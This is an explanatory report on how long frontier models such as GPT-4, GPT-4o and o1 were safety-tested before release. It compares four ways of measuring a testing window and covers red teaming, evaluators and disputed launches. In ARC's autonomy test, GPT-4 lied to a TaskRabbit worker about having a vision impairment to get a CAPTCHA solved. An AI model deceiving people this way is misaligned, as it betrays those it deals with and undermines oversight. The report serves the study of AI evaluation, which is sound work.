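# How long frontier AI models were safety-tested before release, from GPT-4 to the launches of 2025

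## What a testing window measures

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude models and Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Developers cannot predict everything a new model will be able to do, so they test it before release. Much of this testing concerns ordinary quality, and a smaller part concerns severe harm. To assess the risk of severe harm, testers check whether the model could seriously help someone with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, whether it could act on its own in harmful ways, and whether its safeguards hold when people try to get around them.

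A group's testing window is the time it had to safety-test a model before public release. Published figures run from about six months, for GPT-4 in 2023, to a few days for some models released since 2024. Some testers now get days where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The published figures differ in whose window they measure and in which events mark its start and end, so they don't by themselves show a single downward trend.

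### From the end of training to launch

A developer trains a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. In post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant, which includes teaching it to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this order. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests, usually published on the day of release. Many of the known testing times come from system cards.

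Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Two checkpoints taken a month apart can behave quite differently. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards, so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

The developer then runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could give serious help with catastrophic harm or cause it unaided. OpenAI's rules for these are in its Preparedness Framework, a policy from December 2023 that sets out which catastrophic risks the company tests for and what it must do depending on the results. Under the revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model within its scope goes through automated tests. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal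 committee. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, and the committee judges whether the protections are good enough. It then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing another version of the framework.) The length of testing therefore depends partly on the first results, and a model that scores far below every threshold can pass quickly while another is held back for weeks under the same rules.

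A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it takes skilled labour. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account from the British government's testing body, lists the usual methods: rewording prompts, training the model further on the kind of task being tested, breaking its safeguards, and adding software that gives it tools such as internet access. Nobody can be sure when this work is finished. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

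Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to find a model's weaknesses by making it behave harmfully. An expert might spend days trying to get a model to work through the steps of a crime. UK AISI notes that this gives deeper but narrower insight than automated tests, and that its red teamers usually try each scenario only once. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from "probing" by subject experts, who judge how much the model would help a person doing real work in their field.

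Some of this work goes to external evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test the model. Five of them matter most for the record of testing times:

- METR, a US non-profit, tests how far models can carry out long tasks on their own. It went by the name ARC Evals when it tested GPT-4. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.
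- Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend.
- SecureBio tests whether models could help with biological weapons.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests for the British government. Its subjects include chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks and the strength of safeguards. Until February 2025 it was the AI Safety Institute.
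- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its American counterpart and was also called an AI Safety Institute before 2025.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists several more evaluators for GPT-5 alone, including FAR.AI, Pattern Labs and Microsoft's red team. The evaluators depend on the developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side." He sees short testing windows as one result of that dependence.

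What the outsiders find joins the developer's own results, and the developer decides whether to launch.

### Four clocks

Someone who asks how long a developer tested a model could be reading any of four clocks.

The training-to-launch clock runs from the end of main training to the public release. It gives the largest numbers because it includes post-training, product work and waiting as well as safety tests. Its starting point is imprecise, since post-training keeps changing the model for weeks or months. It also misses any testing done before main training ends. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, allows for risk assessment during development and after deployment too.

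The catastrophic-risk clock covers only the developer's own dangerous-capability evaluations. It starts when staff begin running them on a version the company might release and stops when the results reach the people who decide on the release. Many of these tests are automated, so the measured time can be short even if staff skipped none of them. A short time can also mean that staff had no chance to look into a surprising result, and readers can't tell which happened from the length alone.

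The length of a red-teaming period is measured from the first session to the last. Red teamers often come and go during that time, and they may test several checkpoints, so ten weeks of red teaming is rarely ten weeks of steady work on one model.

The external-access clock measures an evaluator's access window, the calendar time during which it could query the model before release. It helps to count calendar days, working days and days of active testing within that window separately. Days of active testing, when the evaluator was running its tests, can be far fewer than the others because the evaluator must first connect its software to the model and later check and write up its findings. According to UK AISI in 2024, its lightest set of automated tests took a few days to run, but one to two weeks in total with quality checks and reporting. Technical limits also reduce testing time. Axios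 reported that researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which the blogger miclchen compiled largely with an AI model, rightly warns that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of evaluation.

The number of days also doesn't measure effort unless the number of people stays the same, and published figures rarely include a headcount. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat the time frame as a separate aspect of access, alongside how deeply evaluators can inspect a model and how much the developer tells them about it. To compare short windows with long ones, they have to assume constant staffing, so that more days mean more expert hours.

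Even the end date of a testing window can be open to dispute. In June 2026 OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and continued testing during that preview, so the window is shorter if it ends at the preview than if it ends at general release. Public release may also be the wrong end point for some dangers, since a developer's own staff use a model before the public does. With GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. This report still ends its windows at public release because nearly all the published figures depend on that date.

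### One launch, four answers

In an invented example, a developer finishes a model's main training on 12 January and releases it on Thursday 12 June. Outside red teamers test successive checkpoints from 3 April until launch. On 22 May the developer picks the version it plans to release and begins its own catastrophic-risk tests, which end on 4 June.

An external evaluator gets access to the same version on Thursday 29 May, ten working days before the launch. It spends the first two days connecting its software. On Monday 2 June it finds that the connection cuts off long tasks, and the developer takes until the evening of 4 June to fix this. The evaluator runs its tests on 5, 6, 9 and 10 June and writes its report on the 11th.

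| What is measured | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to launch | 12 January | 12 June | five months |
| Red teaming | 3 April | 12 June | ten weeks |
| Developer's catastrophic-risk tests | 22 May | 4 June | two weeks |
| Evaluator's access window | 29 May | 12 June | two weeks |
| Evaluator's active testing | 5 June | 10 June | four days |

Different accounts of how long a model was tested can all be accurate because they describe different people's work. The developer's chief executive can say that the company spent five months testing and refining the model, while a red teamer can cite ten weeks. Two weeks is accurate for two groups doing different work, and an employee of the evaluator can truthfully tell a journalist that they had four days.

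Suppose the developer repeats this schedule for its next model. If the press reported five months for the first launch and reports four days for the second, testing time will seem to have fallen by 97 percent, although nothing has changed. It is just as easy to miss a real decline. If a developer kept five months between training and launch but cut its evaluators' time from six weeks to one, anyone who watched only the longer figure would see no change.

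### Early checkpoints and final models

In the invented launch, the evaluator received the version that was later released to the public. If it had instead received the 3 April checkpoint, it would have had access for ten weeks rather than two, with time to design new tests and repeat failed ones. The developer would also have had time to retrain the model in response to the findings. But the developer would have continued post-training for seven more weeks before picking its release version, so the evaluator's results would describe a model that the public never used.

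Longer testing windows involve a trade-off. Charnock and colleagues, who favour them, concede that a model may change so much over a period of weeks that the version tested is too different from the one released. The American and British institutes, which tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, attached a disclaimer that an updated version might yield different findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Early testing is most useful for catching dangers that are already present. It is much weaker evidence that the finished model is safe, because later training can add abilities and alter safeguards.

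The length of a testing window means little unless one also knows which version of the model the evaluator had on which days, since evaluators often get more than one. In November 2025, METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on the 4th and another checkpoint on the 7th. It learned only on the 11th that the second checkpoint was the final one. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally run its evaluations again. It shared a preliminary report with OpenAI on the 14th. METR gives the length of the whole exercise as two weeks, but apart from work on the early checkpoint, the results in its report date from after the bug notice, which came only two days before the preliminary report. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version (METR, 2026).

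### A break or a longer decline

Press reports in April 2025 that months of safety testing had shrunk to days made that year look like a turning point, and it may have been one. Testing times may instead have been falling already through 2024, with the reports drawing attention to a trend well under way. Or the apparent fall may come largely from comparing the time between GPT-4's training and its launch with the time testers had access to later models, in which case the record would show neither a break nor a steady decline.

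Deciding between these requires measuring the testing window the same way, for the same group of testers, at each launch, which is hard to do from the available record. External evaluators had little access for much of the early period. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, found no sign that METR had any special access after its work on GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, and METR's list of evaluations has nothing between March 2023 and August 2024. Many launches in those months have no figure for external access. For later launches, such figures exist only where a developer or an evaluator chose to publish them, and, as miclchen points out, those cases may not be typical of the industry.

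## GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023: the months against which later launches are measured

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after finishing the model's main training. Journalists who reported in April 2025 that testing times had fallen sharply used this launch for comparison.

The main record of those months is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which says that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022" and that staff had been evaluating, attacking and improving it ever since. "Finished" must refer to pretraining, because OpenAI then fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. The model released in March 2023 therefore did not yet exist in August 2022.

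### Six, seven or eight months

There are three different figures for the length of this period, two of them from OpenAI. The third, a little over seven months, is counted to 14 March from OpenAI's statement that it had worked on GPT-4 and its deployment plan "since early August".

According to an early version of the system card, OpenAI spent "eight months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launch. LifeArchitect's reference page *GPT 4* still quotes that wording and gives the period as August 2022 to March 2023, which is eight months if August and March are both counted in full.

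In a later version of the card, the same sentence reads "six months". OpenAI must have edited this version well after launch, since it mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator from later in 2023. In a new footnote to the sentence, OpenAI adds that some safety work, including tests of earlier checkpoints, began even earlier. It gives no more direct explanation in the card for the two-month difference.

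OpenAI also gave a figure of six months publicly, writing in its launch announcement that it had spent "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4" and on its product page that it had spent six months "making GPT-4 safer and more aligned". If that period ended at launch, it began in mid-September 2022, but OpenAI gave no starting date. Both phrases describe changing the model and don't establish that anyone tested it for six months, although later press accounts presented the figure as the time allowed for safety testing.

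OpenAI said it took six months to release GPT-4 partly because it worried that the launch would make rival developers hurry and cut corners. It hired forecasters to predict how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect the race between developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow it down. OpenAI didn't say how much of the delay before March, if any, was for this reason.

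### Who tested which version

OpenAI's system card focuses on two versions of the model. "GPT-4-early" could follow instructions but had few safeguards. "GPT-4-launch", the public version, was trained further to be more helpful and less harmful.

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually worked with more than 50. Their fields included cybersecurity, chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, disinformation, law and healthcare. They had access to early versions of the model, including GPT-4-early, and to later versions with unfinished safeguards. Such access was unusual at the time. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), most experts who had tried to get dangerous information out of ChatGPT had used the public product with its safety features in place.

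The weapons experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. In some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours of research with no loss of accuracy. Its answers were more often vague or wrong when they asked for instructions with many steps. Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. OpenAI did not publish the dates of these sessions or the hours they took, so readers can't tell how long each of the 50 experts spent testing the model.

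The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the test closest to a modern dangerous-capability evaluation. It placed GPT-4 inside a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, given a rented server and a little money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself more robust without human help. ARC also tested smaller parts of the problem, such as a phishing attack on a particular person. In the best-known trial, the model asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

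ARC concluded that the versions it had tested could not replicate on their own. But it could not fine-tune the model for the task, and it did not have the final version, GPT-4-launch, before release. The final version could take in longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the model's risk.

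ARC was no more confident in the result. Three days after the launch, it published *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023), about its work with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* quotes ARC calling its testing so far "insufficient for many reasons". OpenAI's system card gives no figure for how long ARC had access.

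According to the card, OpenAI's staff adversarially tested the launch version, GPT-4-launch, on Friday 10 March 2023, four days before its release. They had already tried several similar versions, but this is the only dated test of this version in the card.

### What took two months to find

In April 2025 a person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is the most direct evidence on record that GPT-4's long testing period mattered. If those capabilities took two months to find, the same testers working in the same way would have missed them in a one-week test.

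What else can be concluded from the tester's account depends on details the tester did not give, such as which capabilities these were and when the two months began. If they began with the first recruitment in August, the discovery would have come around October 2022, early enough for OpenAI to retrain the model several times before launch. For a tester who joined in December, it would have come in February, only weeks before launch.

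One experiment in the system card helps explain why such discoveries can be slow. A red teamer connected GPT-4 to outside tools, including a search engine for scientific papers, a molecule database and a program for planning chemical syntheses. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds that were for sale. The tester ordered one and received it at home. OpenAI warned that someone could use the same method to look for substitutes for dangerous compounds. A standard set of questions would not have revealed this ability, because it appeared only after a chemist had thought of the tools, connected them to GPT-4 and followed the result through to a delivery.

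Some of that time was needed only once, though, because testers who know what GPT-4 could do with a set of chemistry tools can check the next model for the same ability much faster. The two months are therefore better evidence of how long it takes to find an unfamiliar danger than of how much testing time every later model needs.

### Rounds of retraining

OpenAI's staff spent much of the period fixing problems that they and others had found. They worked in rounds. Experts attacked a version of the model, staff collected the failures and trained the model on them, and the experts attacked the result. After testers got GPT-4 to explain how to make dangerous chemicals, for example, OpenAI gathered extra data to teach it to refuse such requests. The company also used GPT-4 itself as an automatic grader, which rewarded the model in training for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless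 ones.

Safety in this sense covered several goals. OpenAI measured GPT-4 as 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to comply with requests for forbidden content. In the same months, the company also worked to make the model state fewer falsehoods, follow instructions more closely and stop refusing innocent questions. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose to about 60 percent, from 30 percent for an earlier version. A company would want most of these improvements in a product even if it were not worried about catastrophe.

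OpenAI built automated tests to measure how often a model produced hate speech, advice on self-harm or help with illegal acts, and used them to compare checkpoints during training. To assess the risks from weapons and autonomous replication, it relied on experts' judgement and ARC's preliminary experiments. OpenAI didn't publish its Preparedness Framework until nine months after GPT-4's launch, so there was no fixed set of catastrophic-risk tests whose duration could be measured.

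### GPT-4 in public before its launch

People outside OpenAI were using GPT-4 before its launch on 14 March 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a chatbot on 7 February, and confirmed on GPT-4's launch day that the chatbot had been running on a version of the model all along. During the preview, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape the search engine (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the chatbot out, according to Business Standard's summary of a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report.

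Microsoft seems to have run an even earlier test in India. Fortune reported in February 2023 that users there had apparently used the same problematic chatbot months before the preview. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". But a *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026 found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 itself on Indian Bing users in 2022, without their knowledge and against OpenAI's advice. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

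Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to examine powerful models before release, and Microsoft counts GPT-4 among the models it reviewed. But Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the model was deployed in the Indian test before the safety board had evaluated it. She didn't think this version posed a huge risk, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), but she was concerned about the precedent because she wanted OpenAI to have processes that people would reliably follow once models became more dangerous. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, adds that OpenAI's chief executive did not tell the company's board of directors about the test.

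These early uses change the length of the window, because public release is supposed to end it.

| What is measured | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to official launch | early August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | just over seven months |
| "Aligning" the model, in OpenAI's words | not published | 14 March 2023 | six months |
| Training to the Bing preview | early August 2022 | 7 February 2023 | about six months |
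| Training to the Indian test | early August 2022 | some time in 2022 | five months at most |
| Dated test of the launch version to launch | 10 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | four days |
| ARC's access | not published | not published | not published |

GPT-4-launch differed from Bing's versions and from most of the versions that the outside experts tested. One can argue that Bing's versions were therefore separate products with their own testing windows, but the same argument would apply to most of the versions the experts tested.

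### How good a baseline GPT-4 is

The best argument for using GPT-4 as a baseline is that the months of testing changed the model. OpenAI brought in outside testers as soon as the main training had ended, let them try successive versions, and retrained the model on what they found. If later testers lost that early access, they lost something valuable, and GPT-4 is a fair standard for judging the loss.

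However, six months is a bad baseline for the few days that evaluators had with later models, because the two figures measure different things. A like-for-like comparison would need the length of ARC's access or the time OpenAI spent on catastrophic-risk tests. The length of ARC's access is unpublished, and catastrophic-risk testing hardly existed as a separate activity.

GPT-4 also looks like an exception for its time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the middle of the work on GPT-4, and published no comparable account of expert testing for it, probably because OpenAI's customers were already widely using the underlying model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 around March 2022, so ChatGPT came out some eight months after its model's training. The gap was at least as long as GPT-4's, but far less testing is on record. ChatGPT's users then did some of the testing for GPT-4,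 since OpenAI trained the new model on false answers they had flagged.

Testing after GPT-4 is harder to judge. OpenAI released an updated version, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023. Piedmont Exedra reported from the Musk trial in May 2026 that one of Musk's lawyers accused OpenAI's chief executive of releasing it without a safety review and falsely telling others that it didn't need one. This is the opposing side's allegation, and the expert witness who criticised such conduct was only assuming it was true.

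## GPT-4o, spring 2024: one week for the catastrophic-risk tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4. The model takes in text, images, audio and video and can answer in text, images or speech. It was OpenAI's first major opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework, and staff ran the required catastrophic-risk tests in one week before launch. By then, outside red teamers had been working on versions of the model for about ten weeks.

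The one-week figure comes from *OpenAI Promised to Make its AI Safe*, a *Washington Post* report of 12 July 2024 that the Sun Journal reprinted. The reporters spoke anonymously with three people familiar with the launch and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which runs the tests. The representative confirmed the figure, so it is better supported than most recorded testing times. He and the critics disagreed only about whether a week was enough.

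### From the April plan to the launch

OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May. They chose it largely in response to Google, according to the *Fortune* article *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). OpenAI knew that Google planned to show new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May, and scheduled its own event for the day before.

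In April the preparedness team's representative realised that testing time would be tight. He spoke with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and they agreed on a "fallback plan". If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

A few weeks before the launch, the preparedness team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It scheduled human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team could therefore do much of the setup before its week began, which matters when comparing that week with an outside evaluator's testing period.

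The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review committee, that the schedule would leave the group little time to analyse the results.

Before testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. The team then did its evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees. Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time, a source told Kahn and colleagues. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not change.

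### Enough time or a failed process

One of the *Post*'s sources complained that OpenAI had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. "We basically failed at the process," the person said. The source objected to the order of events and did not claim that the tests had missed a danger. According to the *Post*, staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated its new safety protocol as an afterthought.

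The preparedness team's representative said that a week was enough to complete the tests and that the team had not skirted them. But he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and called it "just not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been "stressful for our teams". She said OpenAI had done extensive internal and external testing and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

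These accounts are compatible, because the team could have completed every planned test in a week even if the launch date was fixed regardless of the results. The fallback is the best answer to the critics, because a bad result could at least change which version the public received. However, it could only help with problems that the team found and believed were real before 13 May.

GPT-4o may also have needed less testing than GPT-4 had. By OpenAI's own measurements, it only matched the existing GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, so a week of prepared tests is more defensible than it would be for a much more capable model. Its speech capability was much newer, but OpenAI did not release it in May.

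### Nine days and a disputed result

On 27 September 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* described rushed product launches and inadequate safety testing at OpenAI, according to a summary posted on Slashdot as *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) says the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that it was insufficiently tested and too risky.

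Four days later, Kahn and colleagues reported in *Fortune* that multiple sources had independently confirmed aspects of the *Journal*'s timeline. One of their sources said teams had only nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date.

Nine days and "a single week" may well describe the same period. Neither article gives the dates, but if the team received the model on Saturday 4 May, for example, it had nine days before the launch, including one working week. Nine 20-hour days add up to 180 hours, the same as four and a half 40-hour weeks, although exhausted people are more likely to miss things.

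The articles differ more seriously on whether OpenAI finished the tests. The representative told the *Post* that the week was long enough to complete them. *Fortune*'s source said that OpenAI had not fully completed or verified its safety testing by launch, and that the safety team had made only a preliminary assessment that GPT-4o was safe. Perhaps the representative considered a test complete once the team had run it, while the source also expected someone to have checked the results.

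GPT-4o's persuasion rating was disputed after the launch. At the time of the tests, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It had committed not to release a model rated high or critical. It rated GPT-4o medium on persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to act. According to *Fortune*'s source, a safety researcher later found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold and told colleagues that its persuasion risk might be high.

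OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk. It published its evidence in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, twelve weeks after the launch. One experiment tested whether articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o changed people's political opinions more than articles by professional writers did. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases. That put its rating just above the threshold between low and medium, well short of high.

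The card's section on persuasion doesn't mention the later tests, so outsiders can't judge whether they were flawed. If the tests were sound, OpenAI had released a model that its own policy should have held back. If not, the original rating stands, and the episode is much weaker evidence that the short window did any harm. Either way, the question came up too late for the April fallback to help.

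### Ten weeks of red teaming

According to the system card, external red teamers had access to GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. About ten of those sixteen weeks came before the launch. More than 100 people from 29 countries took part, and together they spoke 45 languages. At launch, OpenAI had put the number at more than 70, so many of them seem to have joined later.

The work had four phases. In the first, 10 people tested early checkpoints in single exchanges. In the second, 30 people held longer conversations with versions that had some safeguards. In the third, 65 people tested later checkpoints and candidates for release, and in the last, 65 people tested final candidates through the iPhone app. The card gives no dates for the phases, so it isn't clear how far the testing had got by 13 May.

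Red teaming continued after the launch because OpenAI released the model in stages, starting with only text output in May. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one* reported in July that voice was due in the autumn because safety tests were continuing. The red teamers' brief emphasized the risks of speech, so in June the release relevant to much of their work had not yet happened.

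OpenAI used this longer period to change the model. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's own voice without being asked, so OpenAI built a filter that cuts off speech in any voice the company has not approved. It also trained the model not to identify people by their voices. An early version refused 83 percent of the identification requests it should have refused, and the deployed version refused 98 percent. In the one week before the text launch, OpenAI had hardly any time to retrain the model, and its fallback was to use a different version.

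The catastrophic-risk tests mostly concerned text. OpenAI ran them "throughout model training and development, including a final sweep before model launch", according to the card. The week of testing that the *Post* reported was probably this final sweep. That would fit the fallback plan, which relied on the team having already tested an earlier version.

The card describes what such tests involved:

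- For cybersecurity, GPT-4o had ten attempts at each of 172 hacking puzzles. It solved 19 percent of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1 percent at professional level.
- For biological weapons, experts and novices answered questions with the help of the internet, GPT-4o or a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions.
- For autonomy, the model made 100 attempts at tasks such as setting up another AI model on a rented server. It completed none of them, though it managed some of the steps.

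Some of the published results must have taken more than a week to collect. For the study of persuasion by voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and asked for their opinions again a week later. The card gives no dates for the individual tests, so readers can't tell which ones the team repeated on the final version.

The catastrophic-risk tests took one week and seem to have covered only the version that OpenAI was about to launch, while red teamers tested a series of versions over ten weeks. Testing of GPT-4o therefore began more than a week before its release. But the longer red-teaming period doesn't make up for the short catastrophic-risk tests, because the two groups were largely looking for different problems.

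The system card records no external access before GPT-4o's launch. METR and Apollo Research assessed the model only after its text release. METR gave it 86 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo thought it unlikely that the model was capable of catastrophic scheming. These findings support OpenAI's decision to release the model, but they came too late to inform it. By contrast, METR had tested early versions of GPT-4 before that model's release.

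| What is measured | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to text launch | not published | 13 May 2024 | about seven and a half months at most |
| External red teaming before the text launch | early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | about ten weeks |
| All external red teaming | early March 2024 | late June 2024 | about sixteen weeks |
| Catastrophic-risk tests of the launch version | not published | not published | one week (the *Post*) or nine days (*Fortune*) |
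| METR's and Apollo's access before the text launch | none recorded | none recorded | none recorded |

The upper limit in the first row comes from the training data, which runs to October 2023. OpenAI can't have finished the main training before then but may have finished much later, so it's impossible to say how much shorter this period was than GPT-4's seven months.

### Claims in court

GPT-4o's testing later became an issue in lawsuits. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they alleged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had moved up the launch to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible".

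The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation into just one week, according to reports", and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes similar claims. Both complaints quote the *Post*'s anonymous source on the party, so neither independently confirms the one-week figure.

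Two claims in these complaints remain allegations that the press reports don't support. Neither the *Post* nor *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had planned months of catastrophic-risk tests, and in *Fortune*'s account Murati was the one who refused the extra time.

The week of tests is also only loosely related to the harm at issue in the Raine case, because self-harm was not one of the four catastrophic-risk categories. The red teamers did cover self-harm, and they had far longer. The Raines' argument about the method of testing is stronger. They cite the system card for GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a test about self-harm instructions when it received one question at a time, but 73.5 percent on a test with longer conversations. If OpenAI had relied on single questions before launch, as the Raines infer, more days of the same testing would not have exposed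 the weakness.

OpenAI has defended the launch in court by saying that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company's public statement on the case, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), gives no duration for the testing.

### A promise of more time

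In July 2024, when the *Post* asked about the launch, Held said that OpenAI had committed to giving the process more time in future. The preparedness team's representative said the team had concluded after the launch, "Let's not do it again," and was "rethinking our whole way of doing it."

Neither of them gave a number of days or said whether the extra time would go to OpenAI's own testers, the Safety Advisory Group or external evaluators. GPT-4o was the framework's first big trial, so OpenAI had no earlier testing period for the same tests to return to. The plainest reading of the promise is that the preparedness team would get more than a week with the final version of the next major model.

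Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told the *Post* that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were following their internal policies. OpenAI did not publish the dates of its final tests, even in the system card, so outsiders could not check whether it had kept this promise unless it started publishing them or its staff kept talking to reporters.

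## Outside evaluators from o1-preview to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, September 2024 to February 2025

OpenAI's next major launch after GPT-4o was o1-preview, released with the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024. OpenAI again published no dates for its own final catastrophic-risk tests, but the system card for the two models gives the dates when METR received them and stopped testing (OpenAI, 2024). These are the earliest exact dates in the public record for an outside evaluator's access to a frontier model before release.

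### METR's two weeks with the o1 models

METR received an early version of the larger model, called o1-preview-early, on Monday 26 August. It got o1-mini two days later and o1-preview on Tuesday 3 September. Its testing of all three ended on Monday 9 September.

| Model | METR's access began | METR's testing ended | Length of testing | Start of access to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview-early | 26 August | 9 September | 14 days | 17 days |
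| o1-mini | 28 August | 9 September | 12 days | 15 days |
| o1-preview | 3 September | 9 September | 6 days | 9 days |

METR's staff therefore had at most five working days with o1-preview, and they had to split them among three models. miclchen lists the six days for o1-preview and the twelve for o1-mini but leaves out the early version, which probably helped because METR could start adapting its software to the new type of model a week before o1-preview arrived.

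OpenAI's outside red teamers had more time. They tested successive versions for about six weeks before the launch, from early August to mid-September, compared with ten weeks for GPT-4o.

### What METR measured

As with GPT-4, METR placed each model in a scaffold, a program that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. METR then gave the resulting agents varied tasks that each required many steps in a virtual computer environment.

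In METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. Both o1 models struggled to use tools and respond sensibly to errors. But they seemed better than public models at writing code in a single step, making plans and suggesting corrections to other models' work.

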